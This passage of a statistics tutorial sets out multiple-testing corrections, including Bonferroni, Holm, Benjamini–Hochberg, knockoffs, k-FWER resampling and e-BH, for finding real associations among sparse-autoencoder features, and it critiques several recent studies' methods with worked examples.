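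A shorter list helps only slightly in detecting a single modest association in a mostly null dictionary. A feature with a true $z$ of 3 in each half has about an 18% chance of making the top 200 and then passing at 0.05/200. With a list of 50, it has about a 20% chance, because the easier test at 0.05/50 slightly outweighs the harder selection.

### Four corrections applied to ten p-values

The corrections control two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of rejected null hypotheses that are true, counted as zero when none are rejected. If every null hypothesis is true, the two rates are equal, because the fraction is then one whenever anything is rejected.

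Suppose a small study has ten candidates with held-out p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.09, 0.21, 0.47 and 0.80. Without a correction, six candidates are significant at 0.05.

Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. Here the threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, and two p-values are below it. The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most 0.05 even if the tests are dependent.

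*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improved on this by testing one hypothesis at a time. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the example, 0.001 is below 0.005 and 0.004 is below 0.05/9 = 0.0056, but 0.012 is above 0.05/8 = 0.0063, so Holm's procedure also rejects two hypotheses.

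To see why the later thresholds can be looser, let $m_0$ be the number of null features. Before the procedure first rejects one of them, it can have made at most $m - m_0$ rejections, so that feature's p-value is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The probability that any of the $m_0$ null features has such a small p-value is at most $\alpha$. Holm's procedure never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's and needs no extra assumptions. *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* (Aickin and Gensler, 1996) therefore calls it "uniformly better". With 200 candidates the gain is small, since ten rejections raise the threshold only from 0.00025 to 0.00026.

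The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. If researchers reject every p-value up to $t$, they should expect at most about $mt$ null features among the rejections. Setting $t$ to the $i$-th smallest p-value, $p_{(i)}$, gives $i$ rejections and an estimated false share of $m\,p_{(i)}/i$. The procedure finds

$$k = \max\left\{ i : p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q \right\},$$

where $q$ is the chosen rate, and rejects the $k$ smallest p-values. In the example, 0.024 is below its threshold of 0.025, while 0.041 and all larger p-values are above theirs. The procedure therefore rejects five.

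The procedure searches from the largest p-value downwards, so it can reject a hypothesis whose p-value is above its threshold. If the third p-value were 0.018 instead of 0.012, it would be above its threshold of 0.015, but the procedure would still reject that hypothesis because the fifth p-value is below its own threshold.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure replaces $q$ with $q/(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m)$. For ten tests the sum is 2.93, so every threshold is about a third as large, and the procedure rejects only one hypothesis.

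| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| Rejected | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

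Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, show why correction matters with a trial of a drug for breast cancer that had spread to the bone. The trial compared 18 outcomes. Six had p-values below 0.05, and the trial's report presented all six as significant without correcting for the number of comparisons. Bonferroni's correction keeps two of the six, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps four.

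The difference is usually larger in a longer list. Suppose that 40 of the 200 candidates in the running example have a true $z$ of 3, the other 160 are null, and all the tests are independent and two-sided.

| Correction at 0.05 | Real associations that pass, out of 40 | Null features that pass, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 8 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 10 | 0.04 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 24 | 1 |
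| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 13 | 0.1 |

Controlling the false discovery rate is better when the result is a list that someone will study further, since one wrong entry in 25 does little harm. If a paper's conclusion depends on a single feature, controlling the family-wise error rate is more appropriate, because a false discovery rate of 5% is an average over the whole list, and the entries that barely passed are more likely to be false than the ones at the top.

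Because the researchers fixed the direction of each association on the selection split, they can also use one-sided p-values. This lowers the Bonferroni cut-off for 200 tests from 3.66 to 3.48, so a feature with a true $z$ of 4 passes 70% of the time instead of 63%.

### Near-duplicate features

Candidates are rarely independent, because autoencoders often spread one concept over several features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites evidence that no dictionary size gives a definitive set of basic features. A candidate list might include ten features that fire on nearly the same passages about sailing. Their held-out scores would rise and fall together, so if all ten passed the test, they would count as one finding.

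Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures remain valid when the tests are dependent, but they become too strict. If the 200 candidates were 20 groups of ten identical features, there would be only 20 distinct tests, and Bonferroni's true family-wise error rate would be 0.5% instead of 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would still control the false discovery rate in that case, but its false positives would occur in groups. If all 200 candidates were null, it would report no associations in about 95% of studies and at least ten in the other 5%. Ten or more false associations in one study could easily look like strong converging evidence.

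Copies of a real finding also make it easier for the other features on the list to pass the procedure. In the ten-value example, suppose the top feature had 13 near-copies, each with a p-value of 0.001. The p-value of 0.041 would then rank 19th of 23, with a threshold of 0.0413, so that feature would pass even though the evidence for it had not changed. Under Holm's procedure, the results for the original ten features would stay the same, but under Bonferroni's, the feature with a p-value of 0.004 would no longer pass.

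Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is valid when the test scores have a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher score for a null feature must never make high scores elsewhere less likely. For one-sided tests on normally distributed scores, this holds if no null feature's score is negatively correlated with another score. Autoencoder features can easily violate this condition, for example when two features fire on the same text but were selected in opposite directions, or when one feature's activation keeps another out of the top k in a TopK autoencoder.

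The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is valid under any dependence between tests, but it becomes stricter as the number of tests grows. It divides the nominal false discovery rate by the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 200 tests, the sum is 5.9, so a nominal rate of 5% becomes less than 1%. This is probably more caution than most studies need. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that the arrangement that produces the worst errors in a closely related test is "quite bizarre" and rare in practice.

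A better way to deal with near-duplicates is to group the candidates before testing, by the correlation of their activations on the selection split, and test only one representative per group. If 200 candidates reduce to 60 groups, the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.0008, and a feature with a true $z$ of 3 passes 37% of the time instead of 25%. The number of groups that pass is also a more accurate count of findings. Researchers have to fix the groups before they see the held-out results, because otherwise they could merge features that failed while keeping those that passed separate.

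### Permuting labels and keeping the maximum

Permutation can account for the correlations between features without anyone having to describe them. The method, due to Westfall and Young, works as follows on the held-out split:

1. Compute a t-statistic for each of the 200 candidates, with a standard error that allows for clusters.
2. Shuffle the labels among the 100 prompts, so that all ten responses to a prompt still share a label. Use the same shuffled labels for every feature.
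3. Recompute all 200 t-statistics and record only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times.
5. For each candidate, count the recorded maxima that are at least as large as its original absolute t-statistic. If there are $b$ of them, its adjusted p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

The adjusted p-value needs no further correction, because the comparison is already with the best of 200 results under shuffled labels. If the candidates are independent, 5% of the maxima exceed about 3.66, the same as Bonferroni's cut-off. If they are 20 groups of ten identical features, the cut-off falls to about 3.0. A feature with a true $z$ of 3 then passes about half the time, compared with a quarter under Bonferroni. Course slides from Bioconductor, a genomics software project, also describe higher power as the method's main advantage. They warn, however, that using the maximum assumes that all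 the statistics have the same null distribution. Raw differences in means violate this assumption badly, since features with large activations would produce nearly all the maxima.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a maximum statistic to check a search for features. They gave the small language model Qwen3-1.7B twenty introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and twenty practical ones about recipes and car repairs, and sampled 100 responses to each. They compared 1,633 introspective responses that used words like "consciousness" with 1,994 practical ones. The largest difference in mean activation among about 32,000 features was 31.55. They then shuffled the data 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95% between 0.60 and 3.34, and none reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005. Because each maximum was taken over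 the whole dictionary, the test corrects for the number of features searched without a held-out split.

However, the paper describes shuffling individual responses rather than prompts. Whether a response is introspective or practical depends entirely on its prompt, so the shuffles broke up groups of up to 100 related responses and made the null distribution too narrow. For a feature with an activation of 31.55 on every introspective response and zero on every practical one, shuffling responses gives a difference in mean activation with a standard deviation of about 0.5, while shuffling the 40 prompts gives about 5. The observed difference would still be about six standard deviations from zero, so at least one feature almost certainly distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

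The evidence for other features is weaker than it appears. The difference of 31.55 belongs to a feature that ranked only 15th on the paper's main score. The top-ranked feature had a difference of 11.87, far above the maxima from shuffled responses. But the hypothetical feature above would exceed 11.87 by itself in about 1% of prompt shuffles, and a dictionary can contain many features with activations that large. A t-statistic for each feature and a shuffle by prompt would settle the question. (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do allow for prompts elsewhere, using a cluster bootstrap for the confidence intervals behind their headline claims.)

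### How small a resampled p-value can be

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula for a permutation p-value adds 1 to both counts. Under the null hypothesis, the original labels are one more arrangement, so the observed score is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores. The probability that at most $b$ shuffled scores reach it is therefore $(b+1)/(B+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this is exact when no shuffle repeats another or the original. When shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a slightly too large p-value.

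Many researchers use $b/B$ instead, which can equal zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 p-values will be exactly zero, and these remain significant under any correction. In the running example, with 200 independent null candidates and 999 permutations, the chance of at least one zero would be 18%.

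Adding 1 prevents false certainty but sets a lower limit. If researchers double the smaller tail to get a two-sided p-value, as is usual with the bootstrap, the result can't be below

$$\frac{2}{B+1}.$$

(Counting absolute scores in a permutation test halves this limit.) Suppose that only one of the 200 candidates has a real association, and the researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a rate of 0.1. The procedure can reject the null hypothesis for that candidate alone only if its p-value is at most 0.1/200 = 0.0005, so $B$ must be at least 3,999. With 999 replicates, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002, which is above the procedure's thresholds for the first three ranks. The procedure must then reject the null hypothesis for at least four candidates or for none, however strong the real association is.

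Other corrections need more shuffles than the maximum-statistic method. A Bonferroni correction at 0.05 needs at least 7,999 shuffles for 200 candidates and at least about 655,000 for the whole dictionary. A p-value close to the threshold needs several times as many to be stable. For the maximum-statistic method, 999 shuffles are usually enough because researchers compare its adjusted p-values directly with 0.05.

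Published tables can show this limit. In Chandrahas's reanalysis, all five significant gaps between neighbouring models have the same adjusted p-value, 0.0036. That is 36 times 1/10,000, so it is probably the smallest adjusted value that 9,999 resamples could give. Because the five values are identical, they don't show which gap has the strongest evidence.

Extra replicates can't make up for a shortage of clusters. If the held-out split has only ten templates, five per label, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/252, or about 0.008. The wild cluster bootstrap has a similar limit. A p-value of 0.008 is too large to pass Bonferroni's correction with 200 candidates. Bootstrap p-values are also less reliable at very small thresholds, because they depend on the extreme tail of the resampled distribution, where the approximation is poorest.

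### Intervals for the features that pass

Ordinary 95% intervals are fine if researchers report one for every candidate, because about 5% will miss the true value. If they report intervals only for the features that pass, more than 5% will miss, because the winner's curse also applies to selection on the held-out split.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, proposed intervals that control the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. If $R$ of $m$ candidates pass and the chosen rate is $q$, each interval should have a confidence level of

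$$1 - \frac{R\,q}{m}.$$

In the ten-value example, five of ten candidates pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 0.05, so their intervals should be at the 97.5% level and extend 2.24 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. If 25 of 200 candidates pass, the level is 99.4% and the intervals extend 2.73 standard errors.

The adjusted intervals agree with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The fifth p-value, 0.024, is below 0.025, so the 97.5% intervals for that feature and the four ranked above it exclude zero. The same paper uses this agreement to prove that the procedure also controls errors of direction. Reporting a feature as more active under the incentive when it is really less active therefore also counts as a false discovery.

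Researchers could instead make the intervals wide enough that all $m$ are correct at the same time with 95% probability. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) notes that this guarantee is stronger than the average one, which it implies, but reduces power. With 200 candidates, every interval must extend 3.66 standard errors on either side of its estimate.

### Replication in a different population

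The held-out split comes from the same population as the selection split, so a feature that is null in one is null in the other, and a test on the held-out split is enough. With data from a different population, such as another team's prompts about a different kind of incentive, a feature may be associated with the label in only one of the two populations. Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini (2013) point out in *Deciding whether follow-up studies have replicated findings in a preliminary large-scale "omics" study* that splitting one dataset doesn't address this possibility. They also distinguish an association discovered in the follow-up study from one established in both studies.

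Combining the two datasets into one p-value doesn't establish replication either, since a very strong association in one dataset can be enough to make the combined result significant. Heller and colleagues treat a claim of replication as false if the feature has no true association in at least one of the two datasets. They define a finding's r-value as the lowest false discovery rate at which it counts as replicated.

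Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be a feature's p-values in the first and second study, $m$ the number of features in the first and $R_1$ the number followed up. At a false discovery rate of $q$, the method looks for the largest number $R_2$ such that exactly $R_2$ features satisfy both

$$p_1 \le \frac{R_2}{m}\,c_1 q \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_2 \le \frac{R_2}{R_1}\,c_2 q .$$

The first p-value pays for the whole search and the second only for the features followed up. The constant $c_2$ is usually 0.5. The other constant is

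$$c_1 = \frac{1-c_2}{1-l_{00}(1-c_2 q)},$$

where $l_{00}$ is a cautious guess at the share of features that are null in both studies. With $l_{00} = 0.8$ and $q = 0.05$, $c_1$ is about 2.3.

In the running example, ten replicated findings would each need a $p_1$ below about 0.00007 and a $p_2$ below 0.00125. The $p_1$ threshold corresponds to a score of about 4 on the selection split, but the weakest candidates on the list scored about 2.5. Many candidates therefore couldn't count as replicated, however small their $p_2$.

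Heller and colleagues applied the method to a kidney disease study that tested 444,882 genetic variants and followed up 61. Seven variants had r-values of at most 0.05, and the other 54 had r-values of 1. With $l_{00}$ set to zero, only five met the 0.05 threshold. In a study of Crohn's disease, 52 of 126 variants counted as replicated, including all 30 that the original paper identified with a Bonferroni correction on the follow-up data alone. The method's basic proof assumes that the p-values in the first study are independent. A stricter version that allows any dependence between them reduced the 52 to 34, so researchers with many overlapping features should report results from both versions.

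### Does exploratory work need a correction?

Some researchers object to correction because a feature screen is exploratory. They only want a list of features worth studying, and they expect later experiments to expose the false ones. A strict correction would discard most of the modest associations, and a missed feature may never be tested again. Benjamini and Yekutieli observe that this loss of power has led many practitioners to ignore multiple testing. Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who asked, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" and warned against concentrating only on confirmation.

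The objection is right about the selection split. Researchers can pick their 200 candidates without any correction, since they aren't yet claiming anything about the result. They can also reasonably use an uncorrected held-out test to decide what to study next. Suppose ten of the 200 candidates have a true $z$ of 3 and the rest are null. About 8 or 9 of the ten pass an ordinary 5% test in the selected direction, along with about 5 null features. If each follow-up experiment takes a day, these 13 or so features are a good starting point, even though about a third of them are null.

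Describing all 13 associations as "replicated on held-out data" would mislead readers, though. They will assume that chance is an unlikely explanation for each one, but a third would be false. The later experiments also don't always happen, and an experiment that changes a feature's activation tests a different claim from the association.

Researchers who want to keep exploring can raise the false discovery rate threshold to 0.1 or 0.2 and report it. They can also use post hoc bounds, which Goeman and Solari popularised in 2011, according to the documentation for the sanssouci software package. These bounds let researchers choose any set of features after seeing the results and give an upper limit on how many of them are null. The limit holds for all possible sets at once, so it remains valid even if researchers try several.

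One common version uses the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds and needs a similar assumption of positive dependence. For a chosen set $S$ and a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, the number of null features in $S$ is at most

$$\min_{k}\Big( \#\{i \in S : p_i > \alpha k/m\} + k - 1 \Big).$$

In the ten-value example, six features have uncorrected p-values below 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, the threshold is 0.02, two of the six p-values are above it, and the bound is 2 + 1 = 3. No other $k$ gives a smaller bound. The researchers can therefore keep all six features on their list and state with 90% confidence that at least three have real associations.

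## Controlling false discoveries across the whole dictionary

Splitting the data leaves only half for choosing candidates and half for testing them. Researchers can instead test every feature on all the data, as long as they correct for every feature tested. In the running example, a feature with a true $z$ of 3 in each half has an 18% chance of making the top 200 and then passing a Bonferroni correction on the held-out half. On all 2,000 responses, its true $z$ is 4.2, and it has about a one-in-three chance of passing a Bonferroni correction for all 16,384 features.

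Three recent studies test many autoencoder features at once with methods more refined than the Bonferroni correction. Each tests a different null hypothesis, so a "false discovery" in one may not count as false in another.

### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature. It has the same statistical relations to the other features as the original, but researchers generate it without using the labels, so it can't add any information about them. If a feature predicts the label much better than its copy does, its association with the label is probably real.

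Enkhbayar applied this idea, known as model-X knockoffs, to a sentiment task in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a copy of every feature, such that swapping any set of features with their copies would leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Fit one logistic regression that predicts the label from the features and copies together, with a penalty that shrinks coefficients towards zero.
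3. For each feature, compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its copy's.
4. Select every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$.

The null hypothesis is that the label is independent of the feature, given all the other features in the regression. Nothing then distinguishes the feature from its copy, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of values at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many null features are at or above $t$. The "knockoff+" threshold uses this estimate:

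$$\tau = \min\left\{ t > 0 : \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q \right\}.$$

The method keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$. The added 1 makes the estimate slightly too high. It also means that at $q = 0.1$ the method selects at least ten features or none, because 1 divided by the number selected can't exceed 0.1.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 movie-review texts from SST-2 and the small language model Pythia-70M. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, but estimating their covariances requires more texts than features. Enkhbayar therefore kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This filter doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the tests, but it leaves more than 98% of the dictionary untested, including many rare features. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features.

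The guarantee limits the average false share over many repetitions of the study, so it does not support Enkhbayar's statement that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The threshold formula implies that exactly 11 features had a $W$ of −0.158 or less, which gives an estimated false share of (11 + 1)/129, or 9.3%. If the copies were perfect and those 11 features were all null, the number of null features among the 129 would behave roughly like the number of heads before the twelfth tail in a series of coin tosses. It would average 12, but anything from 4 to 23 would be unsurprising, and the chance that more than 10% of the 129 are false would be about 40%.

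#### The Gaussian stand-in

Knockoffs require no assumptions about how the label depends on the features, but they do require the distribution of the features themselves. Enkhbayar approximates it with a multivariate normal distribution. The copies for text $i$ are then

$$\tilde{\mathbf x}_i = \mathbf x_i - s\,\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf x_i + \mathbf e_i,$$

where $\mathbf x_i$ holds the text's activations with their averages subtracted, $\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the features, and $\mathbf e_i$ is normal noise with covariance matrix $2sI - s^2\Sigma^{-1}$. A larger $s$ makes each copy less like its original.

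This approximation is acknowledged in the abstract, although according to the introduction the method does not assume normality. Autoencoder features are far from normally distributed. For example, the feature with the third-highest $W$ is zero on 95% of the texts, while its copy is almost never exactly zero. The copy has the right average and covariances, but its distribution has a very different shape, so the condition in step 1 fails.

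It is hard to say how much this matters. Regression coefficients depend mostly on sums over thousands of texts, and for common features those sums may be close to normally distributed even when the activations aren't. The approximation is least reliable for rare features. Researchers could check it by keeping the real activations, simulating labels that depend on a known set of features, and counting how many other features the method selects.

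#### What the unselected features mean

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. But failing to select a feature isn't evidence that it is null, and the study's results suggest that some unselected features have real associations with sentiment. Of the 512 values of $W$, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Null features should split about evenly, so the excess of 152 suggests at least about 150 real associations, compared with roughly 117 among the selected features.

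Near-duplicate features are another reason why real associations go unselected. Suppose two features correlate at 0.95 and each has a $z$ of 10 when tested on its own. In a regression that contains both, each has a $z$ of

$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.95}{1 + 0.95}} \approx 1.6,$$

because either one supplies nearly all the information in the other. If they were exact duplicates, both would be null by the knockoff definition, however strongly they tracked sentiment.

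Near-duplicates also weaken the tests of every other feature. The value of $s$ can't exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. If all features have a variance of 1 and one pair correlates at 0.95, that eigenvalue is at most 0.05 and $s$ is at most 0.1. Every copy then has a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Grouping near-duplicates before generating the copies would help with both problems.

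Testing each feature given the others can also help. If the regression includes features that track response length well, a knockoff test would exclude most features that are associated with deception only through length.

The method treats negative values of $W$ as what chance produces for null features, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's suggestion that features with strongly negative values are actively misleading.

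#### Evidence that the selection worked

The paper supports its selection with the gap between selected and unselected features. The average $W$ of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute value of $W$ among the rest, and Cohen's $d$ between the groups was 1.79. This evidence is circular because the method used $W$ to form the groups. Splitting pure normal noise into its top quarter and the rest would give a Cohen's $d$ of about 2.7 by the same formula, and a ratio of about 2.

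The other evidence is that a classifier correctly labelled 77.4% of the texts it was trained on. Enkhbayar attributes this figure in one place to a classifier with all 1,024 columns (512 features and 512 copies), and in another to one with only the 129 selected features. With 1,024 columns of random numbers and no penalty, a linear classifier would label about 72% of its 4,096 training texts correctly. With 129 random columns, it would label only about 57% correctly, so 77.4% would be much better evidence if the classifier used only the selected features.

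The copies are random, so a second run would select a somewhat different set of features, and Enkhbayar reports only one random seed. Enkhbayar predicts that selected features should replicate on new data from the same distribution, but doesn't test this. A test would have been easy, because the SST-2 training data contain far more than 4,096 labelled texts. Many of those texts are fragments of the same sentences, so a fair test would have to keep all fragments of a sentence in the same split. The original analysis treated the fragments as independent.

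### Allowing a few false discoveries

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) tests all the features that appear in a dataset and tolerates a small number of errors. The framework is meant for economists who want to know how a treatment changes what people write. For every text, each feature gets a 1 if it fires on any token and a 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis for each feature is that the treatment doesn't change how often that feature appears.

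Carlson controls the probability of $k$ or more false rejections, a looser version of the family-wise error rate called the $k$-family-wise error rate. With $k = 5$ and a 5% level, researchers can be 95% confident that the list contains at most four null features.

The procedure, which Romano and Wolf developed in 2007, finds its cut-off by resampling:

1. Compute a t-statistic for every feature.
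2. Draw a random number $\xi_i$ from a standard normal distribution for each text $i$. For every feature $j$, compute
$$S_j = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma_j\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i\,(X_{ij} - \bar X_j),$$
where $X_{ij}$ is the text's contribution to the estimated effect, $\bar X_j$ is the average contribution and $\hat\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation.
3. Record the $k$-th largest absolute value of $S_j$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.
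4. Reject the null hypothesis for every feature whose t-statistic is beyond the cut-off. Stop if there are fewer than $k$ rejections.
5. Otherwise, compute a new cut-off from the remaining features plus $k-1$ of the rejected ones, choosing those that make it highest. Test the remaining features again, and continue until a round produces no new rejections.

The random multipliers remove any real effect. Every feature gets the same multipliers, which preserves the correlations between features. Step 5 puts $k-1$ rejected features back because that many could be null without breaking the guarantee.

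Raising $k$ lowers the cut-off. If 5,420 features were independent, the first cut-off would be about 4.4 with $k = 1$ and about 3.6 with $k = 5$.

#### A re-analysis of beliefs about inflation

Carlson's main example uses an experiment by Andre and colleagues on how people explain the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Some participants read an expert's account that blamed demand built up during the pandemic. The next day, participants explained inflation in their own words. Andre and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into 16 categories and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points.

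In the September 2026 revision of the paper, Carlson analysed 758 answers and 5,420 features. With $k = 5$, 162 features changed significantly. A feature for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by nearly as much as the hand-coded category. Others concerned greed and President Biden, and Carlson interprets their changes as a sign that the account reinforced beliefs people already held.

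With $k = 1$, the procedure found 106 features, and Bonferroni's correction found 97, so allowing for the correlations between features added only nine discoveries. Raising $k$ to 5, which tolerates up to four errors, added another 56. Carlson's other re-analyses also found many more features with $k = 5$ than with $k = 1$.

| Texts | Number of texts | Features tested | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
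|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation after reading an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Guesses at why someone joined a political campaign | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Work emails written with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the second and third rows, Carlson found little of interest with $k = 1$ and then tried $k = 5$. The guarantee for $k = 5$ holds only if researchers choose that value in advance. Carlson suggests naming a short list of values beforehand and reporting the smallest one at which each feature passes, which at least shows readers how strong each result is.

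Carlson also shows how to turn the result into a limit on the false share. If the procedure rejects $R$ hypotheses and researchers add the $a$ features with the next-largest statistics, the probability that the false share exceeds

$$\frac{k - 1 + a}{R + a}$$

is at most 5%. With the 162 features above, they could add 13 more and be 95% confident that at most 10% of the 175 were false. This is the kind of claim that Enkhbayar made for the knockoff selection, which guarantees only an average.

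#### Conditions and weak points

Carlson's theorems describe what happens as the sample grows while $k$ stays fixed. One condition requires $k^8 \log^5(pn)/n$ to approach zero, where $p$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of texts. In the inflation study, $\log^5(pn)/n$ alone is about 1,100, and $k = 5$ multiplies it by 390,625. The theorems alone therefore can't justify $k = 5$ with 758 texts, although conditions like this are often much stricter than necessary.

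Carlson therefore recommends placebo tests, in which researchers assign the treatment labels at random, so that every rejection must be false, and count the rejections. On the 879 guesses about a political campaign, $k$ could exceed 1,700 before the procedure made more false rejections than it should. For a particular dataset, placebo tests are better evidence than the theorems.

The theorems also assume that texts are independent. That suits a survey with one answer per person, but not the running example, which has ten responses per prompt. A natural adaptation would average the ten indicators for each prompt and treat the 200 prompts as the observations. Researchers could also replace the random multipliers with label shuffles by prompt and record the fifth-largest t-statistic from each shuffle. A placebo test would also have to shuffle labels by prompt.

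The number of discoveries overstates the number of distinct findings, because several features can respond to the same phrase. In the email study, three of the features respond to "I hope this email finds you well". A treatment that changes the length of texts will also appear to change many concepts. Carlson truncated the emails to 1,500 characters, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

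Carlson holds out some texts, but uses them to check the features' descriptions instead of the associations. A language model reads each description and predicts which held-out texts make the feature fire. Carlson counts a description as good if the predictions are more than 75% accurate. This threshold is very easy to pass for rare features. If a feature fires in 5% of texts, a description that matched none of them would still give predictions that are 95% accurate.

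### E-values from ablations

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tests whether a model needs a feature to do a task by ablating the feature (setting it to zero) and running the model again. Khera compares the results with and without the feature on each prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out.

Khera measures evidence with e-values, which are non-negative statistics with an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If the null is true, an e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. An e-process is a running e-value that researchers can update after every prompt.

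A simple e-process works like a series of bets. Suppose the null hypothesis is that ablating the feature is as likely to improve the model's answer as to worsen it. The e-process starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 whenever ablation worsens the answer and by 0.5 whenever ablation improves it. Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected value stays at 1. If ablation worsens the answer on 80% of prompts, the value typically grows to about 10,000 after 50 prompts.

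Researchers can check an e-process after every prompt and stop whenever they like without raising the error rate. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because a 5% test repeated at five evenly spaced points during data collection has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

#### The e-BH procedure

The e-BH procedure adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. With $m$ features and their e-values sorted from largest to smallest, it finds the largest $i$ for which

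$$e_{(i)} \ge \frac{m}{\alpha i},$$

and rejects the null hypotheses for the top $i$ features.

This procedure controls the false discovery rate at level $\alpha$. If it makes $R$ rejections, every rejected feature has $e_j \ge m/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R \le \alpha e_j/m$. Each false rejection adds $1/R$ to the share of rejections that are false, so it adds at most $\alpha e_j/m$. A null feature's e-value averages at most 1, and there are at most $m$ null features, so the expected share of false rejections is at most $\alpha$. The proof doesn't assume that features are independent, so it also holds for near-duplicate and competing features.

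This protection reduces power when the sample size is fixed. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests, a feature needs an e-value of 4,000. For a normally distributed score, the largest e-value a well-chosen bet could give is $e^{z^2/2}$, so the feature needs a $z$ of at least 4.1. With an ordinary one-sided p-value, a $z$ of 3.5 is enough.

E-values could also make knockoffs less dependent on one random seed. In each knockoff run, researchers give every selected feature the value $m/(1 + \#\{W_j \le -\tau\})$ and every other feature zero. The values for the null features add up to at most $m$ on average, which is enough for e-BH to control the false discovery rate. Researchers can therefore average each feature's values over many runs and apply e-BH to the averages. In Enkhbayar's run, each of the 129 selected features would get 512/12, or about 43.

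#### Khera's results

Khera first used a synthetic task in which the necessary features were known. At a level of 0.05, the procedure made no false discoveries with any of ten random seeds, and it detected features more often when their effects were larger. Ten runs are too few to rule out a false discovery in up to about a quarter of runs.

The second test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, on indirect object identification. In this task, the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The procedure found six of 89 candidate features, and the e-BH formula implies that each had an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six have published descriptions that fit the task, but it is hard to tell how impressive that is without knowing how many of the other 83 also do.

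Khera also ran knockoffs with a Gaussian approximation on the same data, and they selected no features. This doesn't show that e-BH is more powerful, because knockoffs test for an association given the other features, while Khera's procedure tests the effect of removing one. Also, if Khera used the knockoff+ threshold at 0.05, knockoffs could only have selected no features or at least 20. With only six real ones among the 89, they would almost always have selected none.

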